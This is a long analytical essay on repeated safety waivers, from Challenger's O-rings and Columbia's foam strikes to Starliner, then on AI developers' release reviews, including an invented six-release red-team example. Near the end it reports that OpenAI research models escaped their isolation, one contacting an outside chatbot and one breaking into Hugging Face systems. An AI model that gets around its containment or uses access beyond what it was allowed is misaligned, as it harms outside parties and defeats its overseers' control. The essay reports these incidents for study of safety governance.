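Erosion alone did not destroy a booster, so the committee next estimated the chance that a primary ring would both erode and let gas past. About 29 percent of eroded primary rings in both kinds of joint had also let gas past. Multiplying this by the 95 percent chance of erosion gave each field joint a 28 percent chance of both problems at 31°F. If the six field joints behaved independently, the chance that at least one would have both problems was about 86 percent.

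Seven primary rings had both eroded and let gas past, and in two of those cases the gas had damaged the secondary (backup) ring, though the one on 51-C was only heated. The last step required the probability that a damaged secondary ring would fail completely. The committee could not estimate this from the flights because no secondary ring had failed before Challenger, so it left the probability as an unknown for engineers to judge.

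Statisticians who completed this kind of calculation estimated at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced the risk to roughly 2 percent.

The precise numbers are unreliable. Challenger's joints were 22 degrees colder than any in the data, and the committee's 90 percent confidence interval for the chance of erosion was about 50 to 100 percent. That interval also assumes that the curve holds at colder temperatures, and no earlier flight was cold enough to confirm this.

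The flight record was good evidence that cold made damage more likely, but much weaker evidence that cold would stop a ring from sealing. Gas had blown past field-joint primary rings on only two flights, 51-C at 53°F and 61-A at 75°F. The other three cold flights had only erosion or heat marks, and the deepest field-joint erosion, on STS-2, had occurred at 70°F. To judge whether cold would stop a ring from sealing, an auditor would also have needed Thiokol's bench tests. The flight record and the tests together made a reasonable case for staying above 53°F, though neither could show that Challenger would be lost.

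### Whether the problem would have stood out

An auditor in 1985 would not have known which joint was going to fail, so the findings would have depended on where the audit began. By the House committee's figures, the shuttle had 2,369 items graded Criticality 1 or 1R, and the field joint's fail-safe waiver was one of many. Weeks, who signed the waiver, told the Commission that people in the program had thought of the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

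Sorting the parts by grade would not have helped much. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit showed why with an invented example, in which a part with a backup was about 60 times as risky as a part without one because its primary component failed much more often. The nozzle joint was that sort of part, since it officially had a backup but was damaged on most recent flights. The committee wanted NASA to replace words such as "unlikely" with numbers, which would have made such cases easier to find.

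The list of open motor problems was far shorter. In his letter of 24 December, Wear counted 20, although his subtotals of 11 newer problems and 13 older ones add up to 24. Many were minor and did not carry constraints. Wear agreed with Rogers that very few constraints had been waived. Apart from those for the joints, the putty and possibly the nozzle erosion of 1983, he could recall only one, which involved a nozzle part that had come unbonded. Among so few, a constraint that Mulloy had waived for every flight since July should have been easy to notice.

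Wear could speak only for the motor, and nobody gave the Commission a similar count for the rest of the shuttle. Other serious problems were open. The Commission found that an orbiter wheel brake had failed on 61-C and that NASA had not evaluated the failure before launching Challenger. Challenger was due to make the first landing at Kennedy since an earlier brake problem. An auditor for the whole program would have had several urgent findings.

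Independence would not have guaranteed that anyone looked at the joint either. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the Apollo spacecraft fire of 1967, and most of its members could come from outside NASA. The panel had studied the shuttle since 1971, including its brakes and the booster nozzles. The Commission found no indication that the panel had ever examined the booster joints or their damage in flight.

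### Whether anyone would have acted

Headquarters' response to the August 1985 briefing is the best evidence of how managers would have responded to an audit. The shuttle flew again eight days later, so an audit that only repeated the history of the damage would probably have changed nothing.

An audit could still have challenged the recommendation to fly that came with the history. Thiokol said in its charts that the nozzle joint's secondary ring "will seal and will not erode through". It also recommended more tests to establish margins of safety for eroded rings, so it was recommending flight before establishing those margins. An auditor could have compared this with the blow-by on 51-G and told Headquarters that the project had already waived a formal launch constraint on similar grounds.

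Who received the audit would have mattered at least as much as what it found. Mulloy already knew almost all of the findings and had decided to fly, while Aldrich knew less and had authority over the whole program. After the accident, Aldrich told the Commission that weak reporting requirements, inadequate trend analysis and the misstated criticality had all contributed to the launch decision. An audit could have given him evidence of all three by September 1985. But he was speaking in hindsight, and even with that evidence he might have deferred to the booster specialists, as the House committee thought he would have done the night before the launch.

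Acting on the problem would also have meant a long delay. Thompson warned in August 1985 that some of the long-term solutions for the joints would take several years to introduce. Managers had accepted a two-month delay for STS-9, but they might have resisted an audit that implied grounding the fleet for years.

The project had less drastic choices, such as Thompson's stopgap of thicker shims and larger O-rings. It could also have limited each waiver to the conditions that engineers had tested or flown. With a lower limit of 53°F, such a waiver would not have applied on the morning of 28 January, and Mulloy would have needed a new argument to launch. The night before, he complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule at the last moment. He could not have said that about a limit adopted in early December, although he would still have disliked the delays it caused.

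Repairing the nozzle joint alone would not have saved Challenger, except perhaps by luck, if grounding the shuttle for the repair had moved the launch to a warmer day. The field joint that failed had already passed its leak check at 200 psi, and Thiokol was working on separate solutions for the two kinds of joint. The field joint would have remained just as dangerous in cold weather.

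## 1988 to 2026: Columbia and NASA's control of waivers

NASA replaced the field joint before it flew the shuttle again on 29 September 1988. The new joint had a metal lip that limited how far it could open, a third O-ring, and heaters to protect it from the cold. Thousands of other critical parts remained, many of them under waivers. Richard Truly, who succeeded Moore at Headquarters in February 1986, ordered a review of every Criticality 1 and 1R item, and each one needed new approval before it could fly.

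### What changed before 1988

The National Research Council examined how NASA decided on waivers in the same 1988 evaluation whose appendix contains the O-ring statistics. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, quotes the Council's criticism. The Council's committee called the process subjective and saw few formal criteria for approving or rejecting a waiver. Decisions depended almost entirely on the "retention rationale", the written case for keeping a part that did not meet the rule. McIntosh's 1982 argument for flying the field joint on one ring was one such rationale. The committee thought these rationales were slanted toward proving a design safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it. It found no one making an independent, detailed assessment of them.

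That was the check missing from Mulloy's six waivers, and two years after Challenger NASA still did not have it.

In July 1986, NASA's Administrator, James Fletcher, created the Headquarters safety office that the Rogers Commission had recommended. By 2003, the office signed the certificate that cleared each shuttle to fly, so its head could refuse to sign. But the Board found that he had no direct authority over the safety staff at NASA's centers, whose funding came mostly from the programs they checked. In 1990, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". It wanted NASA to fund safety work centrally, but NASA never did.

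In July 2002, six months before Columbia's last launch, a task force repeated the warning. It proposed requiring three "keys" to clear a launch, held separately by NASA, the operating contractor and an independent safety group.

After Challenger, NASA also began to sort anomalies into "out-of-family", meaning outside the expected range or never seen before, and "in-family", meaning within the experience base. This was meant to direct attention to unfamiliar problems, but familiar ones got less as a result, so a fault that kept recurring without causing a disaster could still become less worrying each time. The Rogers Commission had objected to the same test in 1986, when managers called it the data base.

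### Foam strikes before Columbia

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external tank and struck the left wing. The Board thought the tank might have shed foam on every mission, though the shuttle's original designers had not expected foam to be a problem. Large pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the tank's front attachment to the orbiter, on 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

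NASA had always expected to replace damaged heat-shield tiles between flights, and managers came to see foam strikes as part of that maintenance. They had classed earlier losses of foam from the bipod ramp as in-flight anomalies. When a large piece from the ramp hit the base of a booster during STS-112 in October 2002, they gave the problem the lower status of an "action". They set the deadline for dealing with it after the next flight, STS-113, then postponed it until after STS-107, Columbia's last mission.

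The readiness review for STS-113 repeated earlier assessments of foam loss, and nobody challenged them. After that flight landed safely, the review for STS-107 did not discuss the STS-112 strike. While Columbia was in orbit, the head of the Mission Management Team looked up the reasons for clearing STS-113 and called them "lousy" in an e-mail.

In the Board's account, the shuttle kept flying because of how managers classified the foam, not because someone signed a waiver before each launch. An auditor who looked only for waivers could therefore have missed the problem, just as such an auditor could have missed the field joint's fourteen flights without a launch constraint. NASA's problem database included only the foam strikes that managers had classified as in-flight anomalies, so anyone using it to look for a trend would have seen too few.

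The burden of proof again shifted to the engineers, who had to show that the damage to Columbia's wing was dangerous. They asked for pictures of the wing in orbit that could have shown this, but managers refused. Their computer model also made the task harder, because the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris the model was designed to assess.

### Vaughan and the Board

Sally Ride, who served on both the Rogers Commission and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, said she heard "echoes" of Challenger. The Board devoted a chapter to these echoes and used Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" in one of its headings. Vaughan had testified before the Board and then joined its staff to help analyze the organizational causes, so the chapter's agreement with her does not independently confirm her theory. However, the history of the foam strikes was new evidence, and it closely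 fits her account of the O-rings.

The Board also sided with Vaughan against Feynman, arguing that his comparison with Russian roulette was possible only in hindsight, because managers had assessed the risk one launch at a time and each decision had seemed correct. That describes how the managers saw their choices, but someone could have looked at several launches together, and the Board itself faulted NASA for missing the trend in foam strikes.

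The booster field joint's official grade stayed at Criticality 1 after 1982. The Board is therefore wrong to state that, after raising the joint to Criticality 1, NASA demoted it to 1R, much as managers demoted the foam. NASA had officially recognized the joint's danger, which makes the failure to act on it harder to excuse.

### More than 3,000 waivers

At the time of the Columbia accident, the shuttle's Critical Items List contained 5,396 entries. The Board counted 4,222 of these as Criticality 1 or 1R and found that 3,233 of those, about 77 percent, had waivers. More than 36 percent of the waivers, or at least 1,164, had gone ten years without a NASA review.

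These were standing permissions like the field joint's fail-safe waiver of 1983, not decisions for a single flight like Mulloy's. NASA granted one whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part. The lack of review mattered because the shuttle program had changed. In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle operations to one contractor, United Space Alliance. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and NASA gave up tens of thousands of mandatory inspection points. A waiver that nobody had reviewed for ten years predated these changes, so its reasoning might have relied on people or inspections that were no longer there.

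The Board took the number of critical items and waivers as a sign that risk had grown substantially. The House committee had counted 2,369 Criticality 1 and 1R items in 1986, so the list had grown by 78 percent. But a longer list can also mean that engineers looked harder for dangerous parts, as NASA had asked them to after Challenger, so the totals are weak evidence that the shuttle had become more dangerous. The ten-year figure is better evidence of neglect, because a more careful search for dangerous parts does not explain why nobody reviewed the waivers again.

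The waivers would have been hard to review because, according to the Board, only the most expert users could get much out of the waiver section of NASA's problem database. In 1999 a team reviewing the shuttle's maintenance had already reported deficiencies in how the program tracked problems and waivers. It also warned that the program was using its past success to justify taking more risk.

### Taking waivers away from the program

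The Board objected to the shuttle program controlling its own schedule, costs, safety, technical requirements and waivers. It recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority and make it "the sole waiver-granting authority for all technical standards". The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and Headquarters would fund it directly.

This went further than the House committee's 1986 proposal, which would have moved Mulloy's decision up to Aldrich. The Board wanted to move such decisions out of the program, because program managers have to worry about money and deadlines. Aldrich would have been more independent of the boosters than Mulloy, but he also had a shuttle schedule to keep.

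The new authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyze trends and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The power to define anomalies could have mattered more than the power over waivers. A separate authority could have overruled the booster project when it kept O-ring erosion out of Aldrich's anomaly system, and managers when they kept the STS-112 foam strike out of the equivalent category in 2002.

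The Board modeled its proposal partly on SUBSAFE, the program the U.S. Navy started two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. SUBSAFE grants few waivers. A program manager who wants to change a requirement needs approval from both the organization in charge of technical requirements and a separate one that checks compliance. The Board also cited the Navy's nuclear reactor program, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

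Its third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks whether Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The Board gave a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches with this check and 14.6 percent for commercial ones, but the two groups may also have used different rockets and spent different amounts on testing. The three examples show that large technical organizations can work under a rule that an outsider grants the waivers, but not how much safety the rule adds.

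The recommendation did not include an expiry date for waivers or a limit on how often the authority could grant the same one. An independent engineer could still have waived a constraint six times in a row if the reasons seemed convincing. The process would have improved because the person judging those reasons would not have been responsible for delivering a launch.

### The rules after Columbia

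NASA first gave the new authority to its chief engineer and later divided it among officials across the agency. Under the 2021 edition of NPR 7120.5, NASA's main requirements for managing spaceflight programs, engineering, safety and medical staff each have their own line of technical authority, with funding that does not come from the program. A manager who wants relief from a requirement needs the agreement of the official or office responsible for it.

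If a waiver or other decision leaves people at risk, the technical authorities must concur, the people taking the risk or their representatives must consent, and the program manager must formally accept the risk. The consent requirement partly addresses Allinson's complaint that nobody told Challenger's crew about the O-rings. Under the same rules, an employee who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can file a formal dissent, which a higher level of management then resolves.

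On paper, this is a large change from 1985, when Mulloy didn't need agreement from anyone outside his own project. But the program manager still accepts the risk, and the technical authorities usually judge a case the program has prepared. How well this works depends on whether they demand an explanation for a fault before agreeing to fly with it.

### Starliner

NASA's recent experience with Boeing's Starliner capsule is discouraging on that point. On 5 June 2024, Starliner launched on its first crewed test flight, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams toward the International Space Station. Five of its thrusters failed during the approach, and it could no longer move forward to dock. The team recovered four of them and completed the docking. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned in March 2025 on a SpaceX spacecraft.

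The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes at length from the 312-page investigation report, which NASA released in February 2026. Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, said that investigators of those flights had often stopped before they reached the direct cause. Sometimes they applied a fix anyway, and sometimes accepted the fault as "an unexplained anomaly".

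Even before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the limits they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". The investigators concluded that this had mischaracterized the risk's severity and possible effect on the mission. Marshall's 1980 rule for the shuttle would have required a good reason to think the thrusters would not fail on the crewed flight, which was hard to justify after an unexplained failure on each of the two previous flights.

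The danger continued on the way home, when a different thruster failed in the crew module, leaving only one to control the capsule's motion about one axis. The report stated that a crew aboard would have died if that one had failed too.

The investigators interviewed 66 people about how NASA and Boeing made decisions. Some thought optimistic presentations by managers at both organizations had discouraged dissent, and one compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same demand on the night before Challenger's launch, but this time the more cautious side won the final argument, and Wilmore and Williams did not come home on Starliner.

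Managers had reason to want the flight to succeed because NASA was counting on two companies to carry astronauts to the station. NASA has acknowledged that this goal influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and immediately after the mission. The investigators listed it as one of three root causes because it had led the program to accept more risk. The other two were NASA's early hands-off approach to the companies and inadequate systems engineering at Boeing. Launch dates also kept slipping a little at a time. For 41 months of a five-year period before the flight, the launch was supposed to be less than six months away.

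The NASA Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, published in June 2026, reports that NASA also took 21 months to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category. The Inspector General blamed ambiguous reporting rules. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel argued that an earlier decision would have made it much clearer who had authority over the crew's return. As with the foam on STS-112, the choice of category affected how NASA handled the problem.

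Isaacman has since set a condition much like a launch constraint in its original sense. NASA will not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers understand and correct the technical causes and fully qualify the propulsion system. The next flight, Starliner-1, will carry only cargo. Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) describes it as a test of the upgrades that NASA ordered after the 2024 mission. In late October, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gave January 2027 as the scheduled launch date. NASA has therefore kept to the condition so far, but doing so will be harder if the cargo flight leaves something unexplained and the date for a crewed flight is close.

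### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA handled a known fault differently on Orion, the capsule it uses to send astronauts around the Moon. After Orion's first lunar flight, the uncrewed Artemis I mission in 2022, engineers found that pieces of charred material had come off the heat shield in a way they had not predicted. NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) reported that engineers were considering two remedies, a modified shield or a different path through the atmosphere. It also described unexpected melting and erosion of the bolts between Orion's two modules. NASA made small changes to the bolts' design and added protective material around them.

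In December 2024 NASA announced that gas trapped inside the shield had built up pressure and cracked it. The agency decided to keep the shield already installed for Artemis II and change the reentry path. The crew would fly with a design that had a known problem, as shuttle crews had done for years. But NASA had delayed the crewed flight until it could explain the cracking, and it had changed the conditions it held responsible. Mulloy had taken a similar approach with the STS-9 nozzles in 1983.

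Artemis II returned safely with four astronauts on 10 April 2026. After a first inspection, NASA said its heat shield had "performed as expected, with no unusual conditions identified" (quoted in Gizmodo, *So How Did Artemis 2’s Heat Shield Hold Up?*). NASA (2026) confirmed this in October after a more detailed analysis. According to Lausson's *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* (2026), NASA had counted nine places where the shield lost charred material, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

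This is better evidence than a safe landing alone, because NASA had predicted that the new path would reduce the damage, and the damage fell by more than 90 percent. Still, "as expected" could become another version of "within experience base" if NASA treated the nine damaged places as the standard for the next flight. The Artemis II result supports flying this shield on a similar path, but a mission that returned faster or by a different route would need its own analysis.

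## What the case shows about repeated waivers of AI safety reviews

Several times a year, the companies that build the most capable AI models face a decision much like the one made at a Flight Readiness Review. Before releasing a model or letting their own staff use it for real work (internal deployment), they run tests, called evaluations, to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or act against its developers' instructions. If an evaluation runs late, the company cuts it short, or the model does worse than the company hoped, someone has to decide whether to go ahead anyway.

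### Who can approve an exception

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once had a rule that resembled a launch constraint. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

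Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, decide together whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to develop or deploy a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose similar risks. This version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

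Under this policy, a shortened test doesn't need a formal waiver, because Anthropic no longer fixes in advance which tests a model must pass. The two officials judge whether the remaining evidence is enough. The company must track noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described and report them, generally in its next Risk Report, a public assessment that it publishes every three to six months.

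A departure might not become public for about seven months if it happens just after a report's coverage ends, which can be 30 days before publication. By comparison, Mulloy's six waived flights all took place within 167 days. Anthropic has faster channels. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and its board receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible noncompliance. But those updates would include a departure only if someone saw it as noncompliance and reported it.

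About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Marshall's quality staff checked roughly the same thing in 1985, and all six of Mulloy's waivers could have passed such a review.

At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees both. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The critic ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If a standard doesn't specify the confidence required, a company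 can meet it by requiring less confidence, and would then never have to record an exception.

OpenAI added more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before public release. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the advisory group may check the decision at each stage, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. Any employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and the advisory group settles disagreements. But this process covers cases in which a safeguard failed, and a manager who accepts a late test may not consider that an incident.

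The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a written safety argument once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A company governance body must find the argument adequate before the model's public release.

| Developer | Who makes the final decision | How a departure comes to light | Limit on repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Later Risk Reports; staff reports to the board | None |
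| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Disclosure of incidents; oversight by a board committee | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | No separate procedure for exceptions | None stated |

The Columbia investigators recommended that people with no responsibility for cost or schedule make the final decision on NASA's waivers. None of the three frameworks reserves the final decision for such people. OpenAI has started to let outsiders watch more closely. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess the company's models and safeguards from inside, under agreed procedures for disputes and publication. Anthropic has begun similar work. Such assessors could spot a repeated exception but cannot refuse it.

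### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore break the law by ignoring its own framework, but it has probably complied if the framework lets executives decide what evidence is enough and they accept a shorter test.

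The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a register of exceptions. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess at least once a year whether they have followed their own safety framework, list any instances in which they did not, and give the reasons. If the assessment points to further lapses, they must plan a remedy. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. A company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim one, so this exception has an expiry date. Mulloy's waivers of the launch constraint each covered one flight but had no other expiry date.

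In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet both sets of rules. In it, the company notes that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the laws. An auditor would need to know which definition applied to a test before deciding whether anyone had skipped something mandatory.

### Documented lapses

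Anthropic disclosed lapses of its own when it revised its policy in October 2024. It said it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to others. It also thought that standard techniques might have slightly improved the models' performance in some tests. Anthropic judged that the safety risk was minimal, and said it had used the three days to improve the evaluations. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that it kept missing the same deadline with later models.

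Another case involved Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board, which reviewed new releases. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model there. It then confirmed that some tests had included results from an early version, and that the board had not reviewed those tests beforehand but approved them later.

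In 2025, the journalist Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that nobody had told OpenAI's directors about the skipped review, and that one of them learned of it from an employee in a hallway. Hagey also reported that, around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When a director asked for the documents, it emerged that the board had approved only one. If both accounts are right, the same review was missed at least twice within a few months without the directors' knowledge. This is the closest public parallel to Marshall's silence about the launch constraint. It differs from the O-ring waivers because there is no sign that anyone recorded a reason for going ahead and then reused it.

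A company can also hold a safety review but leave too little time for it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk into one week before launching GPT-4o, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Google may have finished its tests by the launch, but outsiders could not check them at that point.

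There is no public record of an AI company waiving the same safety test for the same unresolved reason across a series of models, as Mulloy did with the launch constraint on the nozzle joint. This is weak reassurance, since companies do not have to publish each such decision, and even the Rogers Commission found the launch constraint only because an investigator followed up a record number in a contractor's report.

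### When the rule changes instead

A company that writes its own rules can change them instead of waiving them. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The October 2024 revision, which accompanied its disclosure of the late test, extended the time allowed between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six. It also dropped a requirement for a specific safety buffer between a model's tested abilities and the danger threshold.

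After that change, a test that would have been late under the old rule could be on time. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had made teams run frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough ones. That is a plausible lesson from a year's experience, and revising a rule openly is better than making repeated exceptions to it. But this was evidence about how teams spent their time, not evidence that models had become safer to leave untested for longer.

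Anthropic's board approves changes to its safety standard, and the company publishes them with a list of differences, so outsiders can at least trace how the standard changes. Marshall's managers, by contrast, left the 1980 rule as it was and changed how they interpreted it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework while it held back its largest planned training run of one kind. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model in the top category for hacking ability for the first time and said that this required stronger safeguards.

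An auditor of AI companies would therefore have to compare each model with both the rule in force when the company tested it and earlier versions of that rule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of the company's former safety goals, is a useful example. For a goal on finding weaknesses in its safeguards, it gives the original wording from February 2026, the target date of 1 January 2027 and the completion date of 6 October 2026. A register of exceptions in this form would let readers see whether a company had met its original standard or replaced it.

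### A hypothetical series of six releases

In this invented example, a company releases a new model every two months. Before each release, specialists must try 100 standard ways of getting past the model's safeguards, and the company may release the model only if five or fewer succeed. The test takes 20 working days, but the schedule leaves only five working days between finishing a model and launching it.

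The release manager may waive the full test for one launch if no more than one attack succeeds in a quick sample of 20. The manager must also predict the maximum number of successful attacks that the full test will find. Testers finish the full test after the launch. In the first waiver, the manager writes that a second team of testers will soon end the delay. That team starts work before the third release and cuts the full test to 12 working days.

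| Release | Successes in the 20-attack sample | Manager's predicted maximum in the full test | Successes in the full test, after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 9 | Not finished |

Suppose a reviewer reads each waiver separately, on the day the manager signs it. All six have a signature, an acceptable sample and a prediction in line with the previous model's result, and nobody has reported any harm. The first four would raise no alarm, but in the fifth, a careful reviewer might notice that the predicted maximum of six is above the limit of five.

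The sample is much weaker evidence than it looks. If attacks succeed or fail independently, zero successes in 20 attacks is consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent. A model on which 9 percent of attacks succeed, nearly twice the limit, would still pass about 45 percent of the time.

Counting the waivers also shows that the company never completed the test before a launch in ten months and six releases. Whether or not each waiver was justified, the rule has stopped working as a condition of release. The count cannot show whether the models are dangerous.

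The promised remedy could not have worked even if everything had gone to plan, because the second team reduced the test to 12 days and the schedule allowed only five. Delaying each launch by seven working days would have worked. An auditor could have found the shortfall with simple arithmetic and pointed it out before the third release, much as someone could have checked the 200-pound leak test against the erosion on 51-D and 51-G.

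The most serious finding is that the full test results exceeded the manager's predicted maximum for the third, fourth and fifth models, and the company's limit for the fourth and fifth. Each time, the manager adopted the latest result as the next maximum.

One bad result could be chance, since a test of 100 attacks would produce nine or more successes about 6 percent of the time even if the true success rate were exactly 5 percent. But the five results also rose with each new model, and the chance of that would be less than 1 in 120 if nothing had changed between models. The rise might reflect more skilled testers rather than weaker models, but real attackers can improve too.

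The lack of reported harm is only weak evidence of safety. Even if every release carried the same risk, five releases without a serious incident would rule out only a risk above about 45 percent per release, at 95 percent confidence.

Suppose the full tests had instead found 2, 3, 2, 1 and 2 successes. The company would have granted the same number of waivers, and the auditor would still object that the rule was being ignored. But the auditor might sensibly recommend changing the rule, for instance to allow a small release while the full test continues. An auditor can use the number of waivers to decide where to look, and the test results to help decide whether to recommend enforcing the rule or rewriting it.

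### Where the comparison holds

Safe flights were weak evidence that the O-rings were safe, even though each booster had essentially the same joint. A safe AI release can be even weaker evidence about the next one, because companies usually build each model to be more capable, as if every shuttle launch were colder than the last. A model that cannot plan a cyberattack poses no danger of that kind, even if its safeguards fail the full test. The same failure rate becomes dangerous if its successor can plan one.

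The person who approves an exception is often also responsible for the schedule, as Mulloy was. Anthropic requires a second official to agree, which is an improvement, but its chief executive is responsible for both the company's revenue and its safety. At OpenAI, the strength of the internal reviewers is in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

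Chief executives can still refuse to proceed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive writes that it has several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, but concedes that it has "made many mistakes". He wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. These are significant steps, but a manager who stops for a large and obvious danger may still accept a familiar one. Mulloy accepted a two-month delay for STS-9, and less than two years later he began waiving the launch constraint.

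AI companies can also justify exceptions by pointing to competitors whose systems might be less safe, which NASA could not do for the shuttle. Anthropic's policy allows the company to justify going ahead partly by comparing its models with those of other developers, if its board and trust agree. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announced the change and kept its own protections stronger. This argument can be sound for any single decision, because holding back one model does not remove the others. But if every developer uses it, each company's release helps justify the next company's, and the shared standard can fall even if no company repeatedly waives its own rule.

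### Where it breaks down

A company can withdraw a model or add safeguards after release, but nobody could shut down a solid rocket booster once it was burning. The company in the hypothetical example could have restricted the fourth model as soon as the full test put it over the limit. A short, recorded delay in testing is therefore easier to defend for an AI model than for a booster seal. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has built a control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

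The ability to stop a model quickly is useful only if someone notices the problem and gives the order. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took another two and a half hours. Withdrawing a model also fails if its weights, the numbers that make it work, are already public or stolen, and it cannot undo harm that has already happened.

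Some of the danger arises before a model is released. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, an OpenAI research model that the company did not plan to release got around its controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model had not reached a release review, so there was no review to waive. OpenAI tightened its isolation of research models. After the September failure, it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days and added two independent barriers. Marshall, by contrast, never paused flights when erosion returned after the change to the leak check.

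The second big difference is that models change between releases, while the field joint and nozzle joint kept the same basic design. A weakness in one model may be gone in the next, so six waived tests of six models do not necessarily mean six exposures to the same fault. If a test was skipped once because a contractor was late and once because its questions had leaked, those would be two separate lapses rather than a repeat exception.

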